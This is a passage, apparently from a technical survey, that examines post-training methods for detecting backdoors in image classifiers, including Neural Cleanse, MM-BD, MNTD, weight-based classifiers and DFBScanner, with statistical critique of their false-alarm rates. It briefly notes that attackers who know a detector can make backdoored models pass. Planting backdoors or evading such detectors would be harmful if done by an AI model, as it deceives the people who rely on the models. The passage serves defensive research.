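The verdicts on individual classes were less accurate. In the face model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 unattacked classes. The faster version of the search, which runs in full on only 200 classes, flagged nine unattacked classes. In Trojan Square, the index flagged one unattacked class. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem in practice, because small patterns work unusually well on these classes and their repair method can patch all of them without reducing the model's accuracy. That is reasonable for a defender who plans to repair the model, but a buyer who rejects any model with a flagged class would have rejected the face model because of any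 one of those 23 classes, even if it had no backdoor.

### Why a cut-off of 2 is not a 5% error rate

Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The figure comes from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre. It applies to a single class chosen in advance, whereas the detector picks the most extreme of all the classes.

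Because the detector only flags small triggers, an unattacked class with a normally distributed score has a 2.3% chance of crossing the cut-off. A clean model passes only if none of its $K$ classes does. If the scores are independent, the probability of a false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^K ,$$

which is 21% for 10 classes and 90% for 100. To keep the rate at 5%, the cut-off would have to be about 2.6 for 10 classes and 3.3 for 100. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they treat the median and the MAD as known exactly, and a MAD calculated from ten values is imprecise.

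When Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD, they ran Neural Cleanse on clean models from four datasets. The table compares Neural Cleanse's false-alarm rates with those the formula predicts.

| Dataset | Classes | Predicted false alarms | Neural Cleanse's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90% | 14 of 30 (47%) |
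| TinyImageNet | 200 | 99% | 7 of 10 (70%) |

All four rates are far above 5%, but they don't follow the prediction closely. They don't test the cut-off alone, because Wang and colleagues sometimes adjusted a competitor's threshold to get its best performance. Neural Cleanse also used ten clean pictures per class for CIFAR-10 and only one for the other datasets.

Another reason for the mismatch is that trigger sizes aren't normally distributed. With 1,283 classes, a normal distribution would put about 29 unattacked classes above the cut-off. The backdoored face model had 23, which is close, but the clean version had none, which would be practically impossible if the scores were independent and normal.

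The false alarms also depend on how the defender runs the search. Xiang and colleagues tried four versions of Neural Cleanse on the same 25 clean CIFAR-10 models and got between one and seven false alarms. They also compared the highest index in each clean model with that in each model with a one-source-class chessboard backdoor. The two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could have separated them.

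### The order-statistic p-value

The more classes a model has, the stricter the test must be. The pairwise search and MM-BD adjust for this by calculating an order-statistic p-value, the probability that the most extreme score would be at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no backdoor.

Let $H_0(r)$ be the probability that an unattacked class scores at most $r$. This function describes the null distribution. If $K-1$ unattacked classes have independent scores, the probability that all of them score at most $r$ is $H_0(r)$ multiplied by itself $K-1$ times. The probability that at least one of them scores above the largest observed score $r_{\max}$ is therefore

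$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1} .$$

MM-BD flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05. Suppose $H_0(r_{\max})$ is 0.999, so only one unattacked class in a thousand would score higher. With 10 classes, $p$ is 0.009 and MM-BD flags the model. With 100 classes, $p$ is 0.094 and MM-BD doesn't flag it, because a score this high is more likely to occur by chance when there are more classes.

The same calculation can be applied to Neural Cleanse's results. The target class in its 1,283-class face model had an index of 3.91. If unattacked sizes were normally distributed, the probability of a given class falling that far below the median would be 0.000046, and the p-value for the model would be about 0.06. A test at 0.05 would have just missed the backdoor. In a ten-class model, the same index would give a p-value of 0.0004.

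#### Estimating the null distribution

The defender doesn't know $H_0$ and has to estimate it from the scores of the model under test. Both detectors assume it is a Gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities and has a long upper tail, and fit its parameters to the scores. Xiang and colleagues say other distributions with one long tail, such as the exponential, would also work.

In the pairwise search, small changes are suspicious, so Xiang and colleagues score each ordered pair of classes as 1 divided by the size of the change. This puts the suspicious pairs in the long upper tail of the scores instead of crowding them near zero. A ten-class model has 90 such pairs and so 90 scores.

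Fitting the curve to all 90 scores works badly when there is a backdoor, because the backdoor's own scores stretch the curve and no longer look unusual. When Xiang and colleagues tried this on their three groups of 25 backdoored models, the detector found 12 of the four-pixel backdoors instead of 23, 11 of the chessboards with one source class instead of 23, and 13 of the chessboards with nine source classes instead of 25.

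They therefore leave out the nine largest scores, since a backdoor with a single target class can affect at most nine pairs. In a clean model, however, those nine are ordinary scores that happen to be high. A curve fitted to the other 81 as if they were the whole set would fall off too early, and the nine would then look suspicious. To avoid this, Xiang and colleagues fit the curve only to the range that the 81 scores cover. With $g$ for the density of the null distribution, $G$ for its cumulative probability and $r_{\min}$ for the smallest of the nine omitted scores, they choose the Gamma distribution for which

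$$\frac{g(r)}{G(r_{\min})}, \qquad r < r_{\min},$$

makes the 81 scores most likely. Dividing by $G(r_{\min})$ makes allowance for scores above $r_{\min}$ without using any of them. The shape of the curve below $r_{\min}$ then determines the tail above it, and the p-value is 1 minus $G(r_{\max})^{90}$.

Very small p-values depend heavily on this extrapolation. For one backdoored model, with a trigger that brightened every other pixel by 2%, the p-value was $2.0 \times 10^{-13}$. Ninety scores are enough to tell that the largest is far from the rest, but too few to estimate how often so large a score would occur by chance. The p-value is therefore reliable only if the assumed Gamma distribution is accurate that far into the tail.

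### More false alarms than the threshold promises

If a p-value is correct, it is below 0.05 in 5% of clean models. Two features of MM-BD's test push the rate higher.

The smaller effect comes from the formula's exponent, $K-1$. In a clean model, the largest score is the maximum of all $K$ scores, so it stays below $r$ with probability $H_0(r)^K$. Even if the defender knew $H_0$ exactly, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{K/(K-1)}$, which is 5.5% for 10 classes and 5.05% for 100.

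Leaving out the largest score matters more. MM-BD fits $H_0$ to the other $K-1$ scores because the largest might belong to a backdoor. In a clean model, the largest score is an ordinary one, so leaving it out makes the distribution look lower and narrower than it is. Xiang and colleagues correct for this in the pairwise search, but Wang and colleagues don't mention a correction when they describe MM-BD's test.

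One can calculate this effect exactly if the scores follow an exponential distribution and the defender estimates its mean from all the scores except the largest. With 10 classes, the estimate is 21% too low on average, and a test at the 0.05 level flags 17% of clean models. With 100 classes, leaving out one score matters much less, and the test flags 6.7%. For 10 classes, correcting the exponent lowers the rate only to 16%. Keeping the largest score in the fit lowers it to 1.4%, but the test then misses many backdoors, as the pairwise detector did when Xiang and colleagues fitted all 90 scores. MM-BD fits a Gamma distribution, so these percentages don't apply to it directly, but the error should be in the same direction.

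Wang and colleagues measured MM-BD's error rates on CIFAR-10 at four thresholds.

| Threshold for the p-value | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

At a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate is 11.3%, more than twice the nominal rate. The exact figure is doubtful, because no whole number of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 models in the main experiment gives 11.3%. Wang and colleagues report 13.3% for that experiment, or four models. If the true rate were 5%, four or more false alarms in 30 would occur about 6% of the time, so that result alone is weak evidence of a problem. The next row of the table is stronger evidence, because the false positive rate is the same at 0.02, which suggests that all the flagged clean models had p-values below 0.02. If there were four of them, a correct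 test would produce four or more only about 0.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to estimating the null distribution from only nine scores. The reviewers who accepted the paper also listed the high false positive rate with few classes as a concern. The results with more classes mostly fit this explanation. MM-BD flagged no clean models with 100 or 200 classes. It did raise false alarms on traffic signs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to uneven class sizes.

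A buyer can reduce false alarms by choosing a lower threshold, but going from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced MM-BD's true positive rate by nine percentage points. Even with no false alarms among 30 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 12%.

The pairwise search initially erred in the opposite direction. It flagged none of 25 clean models at a threshold of 0.05. At 0.2, where a correct test would flag about five, its variants flagged zero to two. The clean models' p-values averaged 0.59 in the standard version, compared with 0.5 for a correct test. Xiang and colleagues found that few of the clean models' scores lay in the upper tail, so the Gamma distribution overestimated how often high scores occur.

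In the experiments for *MM-BD*, however, the pairwise search flagged 7 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models. The dataset and the number of clean pictures per class were the same, and the two research groups overlapped, but the networks had a different design and were trained for less time. A false positive rate measured on one batch of models may therefore be wrong for another. Clean reference models can provide a guaranteed rate, but these detectors are meant for defenders who have no such models.

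### Pairs of classes that the model already confuses

Some false alarms come from pairs of classes that the model confuses even without an attack. To correct for this, the pairwise search can add an amount, calculated by fitting a curve, to the size of the change it found.

While searching for a change that turns cats into dogs, the detector records the size $d_\tau$ of the change after each step $\tau$ and the fraction $\rho_\tau$ of cats that the model then labels as dogs. Xiang and colleagues fit a polynomial to these points after shifting them all to the right by an unknown amount $d_0$:

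$$\min_{d_0,\,a_1,\dots,a_M} \; \sum_{\tau} \Big[ \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m (d_\tau + d_0)^m - \rho_\tau \Big]^2 .$$

The polynomial has no constant term, so it passes through the origin, where a change of size zero causes no errors. The fitted shift is the one that makes the recorded points consistent with such a curve. Xiang and colleagues used a polynomial of degree 3 and found that degrees 2, 4 and 5 gave similar results.

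Suppose the model labels 10% of cats as dogs before the search begins, the search succeeds with a change of size 0.5, and the best shift is 0.2. The corrected size is 0.7, and the score falls from 1/0.5 = 2.0 to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4. If the model makes no such errors on the clean pictures, the correction is zero.

The correction requires enough clean pictures to measure the confusion. If the model labels 5% of cats as dogs, a defender with ten cat pictures has a 60% chance of seeing no errors, in which case they would leave the score uncorrected.

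### Two classes

Neither the anomaly index nor the order-statistic p-value works for classifiers with only two classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". With two trigger sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the MAD equals that distance. The index is then 1 divided by 1.4826, or 0.67, for both classes, whether the triggers cover 70 and 80 pixels or 1 and 1,000. MM-BD's order-statistic test would have to estimate a distribution from the one remaining score.

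*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) tests each class separately rather than comparing classes. It checks whether a change that makes the model misclassify one picture also makes it misclassify others.

For a clean picture $x$, the detector looks for the smallest change $v$ that makes the model misclassify it:

$$\min_v \; \|v\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+v) \ne f(x) .$$

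The detector then adds $v$ to the other clean pictures of the same class and measures the share that the model misclassifies. Because a search finds only an approximate minimum, the detector repeats it from random starting points and counts a picture if any of the resulting changes causes the model to misclassify it. It stops when several searches in a row add no new pictures. The average share over all the pictures $x$ estimates the expected transferability (ET) of the class, the probability that a minimal change for one random picture also works on another. If ET is above ½ for one class, the detector concludes that the other class is a backdoor target.

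#### Why the threshold can be ½

Take two random pictures of the same class. Either each picture's change works on the other, or neither does, or only one does. Let $P_{\text{both}}$ and $P_{\text{neither}}$ be the probabilities of the first two outcomes, so that the probability that exactly one change works is $1 - P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}$. The expected number of successes in the two attempts is

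$$2\,\text{ET} = 2P_{\text{both}} + (1 - P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}),$$

and therefore

$$\text{ET} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}) .$$

ET is above ½ exactly when mutual success is more likely than mutual failure.

In a clean model, the smallest change for one picture only just pushes that picture over the boundary between the classes, and it usually fails on another picture. Xiang and colleagues therefore expect $P_{\text{neither}}$ to be above ½, based on the research on adversarial examples that inspired the pairwise search. They also prove that $P_{\text{both}}$ approaches zero as the search gets closer to the true minimum. With a backdoor, the trigger is a small change that works on nearly every picture, so the searches for different pictures tend to find something like it.

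Suppose that in a clean model, both changes work for 5% of picture pairs and neither works for 70%. ET is then 0.175. If a backdoor changes these figures to 80% and 10%, ET rises to 0.85.

Unlike a threshold for trigger size, this threshold doesn't depend on image size or the number of classes. Xiang and colleagues derive the same value of ½ for patch triggers and report that it worked on six image datasets. Since the test handles each class separately, it can find backdoors for both classes of a two-class model, or several backdoors in a larger one.

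However, the formula holds for every model, with or without a backdoor, so the test works only if mutual failure is the more likely outcome in clean models. Xiang and colleagues support this assumption with experiments and a proof for a simplified linear classifier. If a clean model has a natural trigger, a small pattern that makes the model assign many pictures to one class, ET can be above ½ without an attack. The fixed threshold also doesn't correspond to a particular false positive rate, so a defender who wants a rate of 1% instead of 5% has to measure ET on clean models to choose a threshold.

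### Backdoors with many target classes

Neural Cleanse assumes that most classes are unattacked. Suppose an attacker targets six classes of a ten-class model, and the trigger sizes are 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 78, 80, 83 and 90. The median is 22.5 and the MAD is 4, so the smallest trigger has an index of only 0.8. The four unattacked classes are the outliers, but the test doesn't flag them because their triggers are large.

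An all-to-all backdoor leaves no unattacked classes from which to estimate a null distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *MM-BD* that a test can't work in this case if it has no reference models and only compares the classes with each other.

The maximum margin itself is still informative. Wang and colleagues trained ten all-to-all CIFAR-10 models, with a separate patch trigger for each pair of source and target classes, and compared their margins with those of classes in ten clean models. For false positive rates up to 0.25, the area under the ROC curve was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, so a threshold could separate the attacked classes from the unattacked ones almost perfectly. But the defender needs clean models, or equivalent knowledge of the task, to choose that threshold. These false positive rates are also per class. The rate per model would be higher, because a ten-class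 model is tested once per class, with a chance of a false alarm each time.

#### Looking for pairs that share a trigger

An all-to-all backdoor attacks every class, but in a ten-class model it involves only 10 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, because each source class has one target. The other 80 pairs can be used to estimate a null distribution. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses this to detect backdoors with any number of source classes, each with its own target.

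Clean models also have class pairs that a small change can connect, so testing the pairs' trigger sizes directly would cause false alarms. UMD instead looks for pairs whose triggers also work on each other. It first runs a trigger search for every pair. It then adds the trigger from one pair, say automobile to truck, to clean pictures of frogs and measures the fraction that the model labels as ships. This fraction is the transferability from the automobile-truck pair to the frog-ship pair. With 90 pairs, there are 8,010 such measurements.

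If one trigger makes the model classify automobiles as trucks and frogs as ships, the pattern recovered for either pair should work on the other. There is no particular reason to expect a small natural change that makes it classify cats as dogs to also make it classify horses as deer. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a trigger recovered for one attacked pair transfers to another attacked pair at least as well as to an unattacked one.

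UMD then uses clustering to select a group of pairs that have high transferability among themselves and low transferability to the rest. Finally, it combines the group's trigger sizes into one statistic and tests whether this is unusually extreme, with a threshold that depends on the number of classes. UMD therefore reports a backdoor only if the pairs in a group share a trigger and that trigger is small. Xiang and colleagues report that its average detection accuracy was higher than that of the best competing detectors by 17% on CIFAR-10, 4% on GTSRB and 8% on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs. Some of the competitors had the advantage of reference models.

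UMD relies on all attacked pairs having the same trigger. Wang and colleagues' all-to-all models don't meet this condition because each pair had its own patch. Xiang and colleagues say that a simple extension of UMD handles backdoors with several triggers, each with its own target class. When a backdoor has only one attacked pair, UMD has no other to compare it with, but it still worked in their experiments. They attribute this to collateral damage, meaning that a trigger meant for one source class often works on similar classes too.

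### How many alarms are correct

*MM-BD* describes a p-value below 0.05 as a detection with 95% confidence. *Neural Cleanse* goes further, saying that an index above 3 indicates a more than 99.7% probability that the model is infected. Both figures describe how rarely a clean model would produce such a score, if the assumptions hold. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

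If one model in 100 has a backdoor, only 7.5% of MM-BD's alarms would be correct, given its measured true positive rate of 91.3% and false positive rate of 11.3%. This is close to the one in twelve for L-RED. If half the models had a backdoor, 89% of MM-BD's alarms would be correct. Published experiments usually include at least as many backdoored models as clean ones, which makes an alarm look more reliable than it would be for most buyers.

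A negative result is more informative when one model in 100 has a backdoor. If a buyer tests 10,000 models, roughly 8,790 pass, and about nine of these have a backdoor. Passing therefore reduces the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

With a threshold of 0.01, MM-BD's measured rates imply that 11% of its alarms are correct. At 0.005, that share depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, which nobody has measured precisely. If the true rate were the nominal 0.5%, 62% of the alarms would be correct, but if it were 12%, which the experiment doesn't rule out, only about 6% would be. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 1%, experimenters would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

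A buyer can also run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as MM-BD and its errors were independent, 40% of the models that both detectors flagged would have a backdoor. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a class that is unusually easy to reach in a clean model may have both a small trigger and a large margin.

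## Verdicts from weights or from answers to fixed queries

The tests in the previous section compare a model's classes with each other. A defender with reference models can instead classify the whole model as clean or backdoored, by turning each reference model into a list of numbers and training a second classifier on the lists. The numbers can be the model's outputs on a few fixed images or values calculated from its weights.

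### Optimising the query images

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) feed up to ten query images to a model and join the logits into one list, so ten queries to a ten-class model give 100 numbers. A simple classifier then turns the list into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

Ordinary photographs would make poor queries, because clean and backdoored models give much the same outputs on them. The method therefore adjusts the pixels of the queries and the classifier together. With $f_n$ for reference model $n$, $z_1,\dots,z_M$ for the queries, $h$ for the classifier, and $c_n$ equal to 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean, it looks for

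$$\min_{z,\,h} \; \sum_{n} L\Big(h\big(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big),\, c_n\Big) + \lambda \sum_{m} R(z_m).$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $R$ keeps the queries smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. The defender backpropagates the classifier's error through each reference model to the pixels, which requires the reference models' weights. The defender needs only the suspect model's outputs on the finished queries.

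Kolouri and colleagues think each query comes to contain many possible triggers. A convolutional network responds to a feature almost wherever it appears in the image, so a network that has learned one of these triggers is likely to react to the query.

They trained 1,000 CIFAR-10 models and about 2,000 models for each of the other datasets, half of them with a backdoor. Each backdoor had one source class, one target class and a small patch as its trigger. They made 20 patches and used ten for the reference models and the other ten for the test models. The table shows the AUC with ten optimised queries and with ten images of random noise.

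| Dataset and network type | Noise images | Optimised images | Neural Cleanse variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 0.58 | 0.96 | not run |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 0.54 | 0.92 | not run |

Outside MNIST, noise images detect backdoors little better than guessing, so most of the optimised queries' advantage over guessing comes from the optimisation. The last column is weaker evidence about Neural Cleanse itself, because Kolouri and colleagues tested their own variant of it. The variant searches each pair of classes for a trigger of known size and scores the model by its most successful pair, without comparing that pair with the others. It took about four minutes on a CIFAR-10 model, while the optimised queries took 18 milliseconds.

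The test patches were new but the same size as those in the reference models. When Kolouri and colleagues optimised five queries on traffic-sign models with 7 by 7 pixel patches and tested them on models with 5 by 5 patches, the AUC was 0.83. With the sizes swapped, it was 0.80. With matching sizes, five queries had reached 0.88 on one type of network and 0.96 on the other. The queries also worked on networks of varying depth and width and, with less sensitivity, on a different type of network.

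This method needs clean images to train the reference models, but not to check a suspect model. In these experiments, the reference models were trained on the same datasets as the test models. A buyer without the training data would have to find a comparable dataset first.

### Reference models from a small clean set

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD, a detector that needs far less data. It also optimises ten queries together with a classifier, but the defender trains the reference models on a clean set only 2% the size of the full training set. For CIFAR-10, that is 1,000 images, and the resulting models reach only 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. The method assumes that a backdoor affects a poor model's outputs in much the same way as a good one's.

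The defender doesn't know which trigger the attacker chose, so MNTD gives each backdoored reference model a blended trigger with a random mask, pattern, blending factor $\alpha$ and target class. For images, the trigger has a 20% chance of covering the whole picture, with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.2. Otherwise it is a square of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels in a random place. A quarter of these squares are opaque, and the rest have $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The amount of poisoned data varies randomly between 5% and 50% of the clean set. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 backdoored models this way, and 2,048 clean ones that differed only in their random starting weights.

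The detector was tested on 256 clean models per dataset and 256 backdoored models per trigger type. The table shows its AUC on the image models.

| Detector | MNIST, patch | MNIST, blended | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.955 |
| MNTD, clean reference models only | 0.616 | 0.5 or less | 0.640 | 0.738 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.537 | 0.572 |

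Across all nine tests, which also covered speech, electricity use and film reviews, MNTD's average AUC was 0.97. The version in the second row learns what clean models look like and flags any model that differs. A defender can use it without guessing the attack, but it is unreliable on images. Xu and colleagues don't know why it works on some tasks and fails on others.

The attacks in these tests closely resemble those in the reference models. Xu and colleagues excluded exact duplicates, but the patches in both had random pixels and the same range of sizes. The table therefore measures how well MNTD detects new triggers of a familiar kind. Xu and colleagues report that MNTD also generalises to attacks it wasn't trained on, including all-to-all backdoors. A defender can add further types of trigger to the random draw, but only types that somebody has already described.

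MNTD gave good results on the two patch tests with only 128 clean and 128 backdoored reference models, so it doesn't always need thousands.

Kolouri and colleagues found that an attacker with full access to their queries and classifier can produce backdoored models that pass the test. Xu and colleagues built a version of MNTD that chooses part of the detector at random when it runs. This version kept an AUC of about 0.90 against attackers who knew the rest of the detector.

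### Why the order of the neurons matters

A defender who has the model's weights can skip the queries and give the weights directly to the classifier. This is difficult because the same network can have its neurons in many different orders.

Suppose a network has one positive input $x$ and two hidden neurons. Neuron A doubles $x$ and passes the result on with a weight of 3. Neuron B passes $x$ on unchanged with a weight of 5. The output is $2 \times 3x + 1 \times 5x = 11x$. Swapping the neurons leaves the output at $11x$ but changes the list of outgoing weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3). Training from random starting weights can end in either order, and ten neurons have about 3.6 million possible orders.

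Now suppose clean models have outgoing weights of 3 and 5, and backdoored ones have 1 and 7, in either order. The defender's reference models contain the lists (3, 5), (5, 3), (1, 7) and (7, 1). A linear classifier multiplies each number in a list by a fixed factor, adds the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. The two clean lists average (4, 4), and so do the two backdoored ones, so no choice of factors and cut-off can separate the groups. If the defender sorts each list in ascending order first, clean models give (3, 5) and backdoored ones give (1, 7), and a cut-off of 6 on the second number separates them.

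Sorting also discards the information about which incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same neuron. If neuron A's outgoing weight were 5 and neuron B's were 3, the output would be $13x$ instead of $11x$. The sorted incoming weights would still be (1, 2) and the sorted outgoing weights (3, 5), so the classifier couldn't distinguish the two networks.

### Turning weights into a score

The simplest detectors avoid the problem by using numbers that don't depend on the order. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one that calculates summary statistics for each layer or channel, such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the standard deviation, various norms and the singular values (which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions). A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from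 the reference models which combinations indicate a backdoor. In the two-neuron example, the standard deviation would be enough, because it is 1 for the clean models and 3 for the backdoored ones.

It is harder to say what the statistics should look like in real networks. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. The average size of the weights was no better than guessing for detecting backdoors, even though one might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the size of each layer's weights separately classified 64% of the models correctly, so the sizes contain some information about the backdoor.

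#### A linear classifier on the weights

Huster and colleagues' own detector uses individual weights. If $\theta$ is the list of a model's weights, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \theta + b)}},$$

where the factors $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to the reference models. A network can have a hundred million weights, while the defender may have a hundred reference models, so many weights will differ between the two groups by chance. The detector therefore first ranks the network's blocks of weights by how well each one alone classifies reference models held out from the fitting, and keeps the best 25. From these it selects the 1,000 weights with the largest value of

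$$\sigma_k = |\text{AUC}_k - 0.5| ,$$

where $\text{AUC}_k$ measures how well weight $k$ separates the reference models by itself. A weight that tends to be lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that tends to be higher, which is why the formula ignores the sign.

Many image classifiers start from a public pre-trained network, which the trainer adapts to a new task. For these, Huster and colleagues subtract the public network's weights so that their detector receives only the changes made during adaptation. They also divide each block by its standard deviation.

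The effect of sorting was tested on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, all of which were trained from random weights. Each task had 250 labelled models, half of them backdoored, and the detector was trained on 90% of the 250.

| Task and network | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five-layer convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
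| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Models adapted from the same pre-trained network probably keep their neurons in roughly the same order, so sorting the neurons discards useful information about their positions. On two of three such networks from a TrojAI round, sorting lowered the AUC by almost 0.2, though Huster and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A defender therefore needs to know whether the suspect model started from a pre-trained network, and preferably which one.

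The method generally needs about 50 reference models with the same architecture as the suspect. To test how much it depends on the trigger, Huster and colleagues trained 400 models on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, using a chessboard or a watermark as the trigger. They fitted the detector to models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it, so a change of trigger alone may do little harm if sorting is used. But in a TrojAI round where both the triggers and the models' training data differed from those of the reference models, the detector was hardly better than guessing.

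#### Networks that ignore the order

One TrojAI team, from the research institute SRI, built the second classifier so that reordering the neurons can't change its output. For a list of $N$ weights $x_1, \dots, x_N$, any such function has the following form if it contains no powers above the second:

$$f(x) = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2 .$$

It has four constants to learn, however long the list is. Without the restriction it would have $N^2 + N + 1$, or about a million for 1,000 weights. In the two-neuron example, the weights sum to 8 in both the clean and the backdoored models, but their squares sum to 34 in the clean models and 50 in the backdoored ones, so the term with $c$ can separate them.

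The weights of a real layer form a table whose rows and columns can both be reordered. Handling both requires more kinds of sum, and the team stacked layers of these sums into a deep network. Unlike sorting, this method preserves which weights share a row or column.

It also uses a lot of memory. Reese and colleagues report that the calculation for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights didn't fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. They therefore tried the raw weights only on small malware detectors, and used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues for image models. The histogram version often did worse than other teams' detectors. They suspect that histograms lose too much information, and that designing their classifiers to ignore the order of the layers may also have been a mistake.

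All these methods may struggle with large networks. Reese and colleagues found that detection from layer statistics became less accurate as the network grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They suggest that a large network has more weights than it needs, so many small changes can add up to a backdoor. They also warn that the decline may partly reflect too few reference models, because a larger network yields more statistics and learning from them requires more reference models.

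### The final layer alone

The last layer of most classifiers gives class $c$ the logit $w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$, where $h(x)$ are the activations of the layer before it, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the class's weights and bias. These activations usually can't be negative. If a trigger works on every class, the classifier must assign a much wider range of activations to the target class than to other classes, and the target class's weights tend to become more positive.

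A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego, adds up each class's weights and looks for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test. The test divides the gap between the largest sum and the next largest by the whole range. For sums of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 8, the result is 7/10. The test can run without reference models, although Reese and colleagues say these help choose a cut-off, because normal variation differs between architectures and datasets.

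Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain why the sum of the weights can miss a backdoor. Suppose the trigger changes the activations from $h(x)$ to $h(x) + \delta$. For the target class $t$ to beat class $j$ by a margin of at least $\Delta$, the network must satisfy

$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot h(x) + (w_t - w_j)\cdot \delta + (b_t - b_j) \ge \Delta .$$

The first term is the target's lead on the clean picture. If the picture belongs to class $j$ and this lead is −4, a margin of 1 requires the other two terms to add up to at least 5. Training can achieve this by aligning the target's weights with $\delta$, raising its bias, or both. In one ResNet18 with a blended trigger, the target class had the largest bias but not an unusually large average weight.

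Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore calculates up to 62 indicators for each class from its final-layer weights and bias. Among them are the mean and spread of the weights, the length of the weight vector, the size of the bias, and the angle to the other classes' weight vectors. Other indicators measure how far each of these values lies from the values for the other classes. The average of the indicators is the score of the class. The detector then compares the list of class scores $s$ with the average list $\bar{s}$ of clean reference models, and flags the model if

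$$\cos(s, \bar{s}) = \frac{s \cdot \bar{s}}{\|s\|\,\|\bar{s}\|} < \lambda .$$

Suppose the clean average for three classes is (0.5, 0.4, 0.5). A model with scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.98 to that average, and a second model with scores of (0.4, 0.9, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.85. With $\lambda = 0.95$, DFBScanner flags only the second model and reports its highest-scoring class as the target.

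Because the detector compares the suspect model with clean reference models, it doesn't treat a class's unusual weights as evidence of a backdoor if they are unusual in the clean models too, perhaps because the class has more training images. The comparison works even when every class is attacked, and the detector flagged all 120 all-to-all models in the tests. But the reference models must have the same classes in the same order as the suspect model.

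#### Speed and accuracy

DFBScanner takes about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, not counting loading time. Yu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95% on a sample of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. On their full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the rates were 97.22% and 4.19%.

The false alarms therefore rose from 2 in 210 clean models to 16 in 382. Yu and colleagues say they drew the smaller set at random from the larger one, but a random draw would include two or fewer of the 16 false alarms only about once in a thousand times. The rate from the larger set is safer to use, and for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet it was 7.1%.

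On the smaller set, a detector that uses only the average final-layer weights found 64% of the backdoors and flagged 11% of the clean models. BARBIE, a 2025 detector that examines the later layers, found 88% but flagged 59% of the clean models. Yu and colleagues suspect that BARBIE's decision boundary works poorly for clean models trained from different random starting points. They ran these comparisons themselves, on types of attack they had also used to configure DFBScanner.

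DFBScanner's accuracy depends on the network's architecture. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 96% of the backdoors in four types of network, but 80% in VGG16 and 66% in a small convolutional network. Yu and colleagues think that in these two networks, the traces of the backdoor spread over several fully connected layers, so the last layer shows less of them. An attacker who knows how DFBScanner works can hide most backdoors from it, but the model loses some accuracy.

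Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored reference models to configure the method, although they call it data-free. They chose the indicators and $\lambda$ separately for each combination of dataset and architecture. The choice of attacks mattered less, since leaving a random half of the attack types out of the reference models lowered the detection rate by at most three percentage points.

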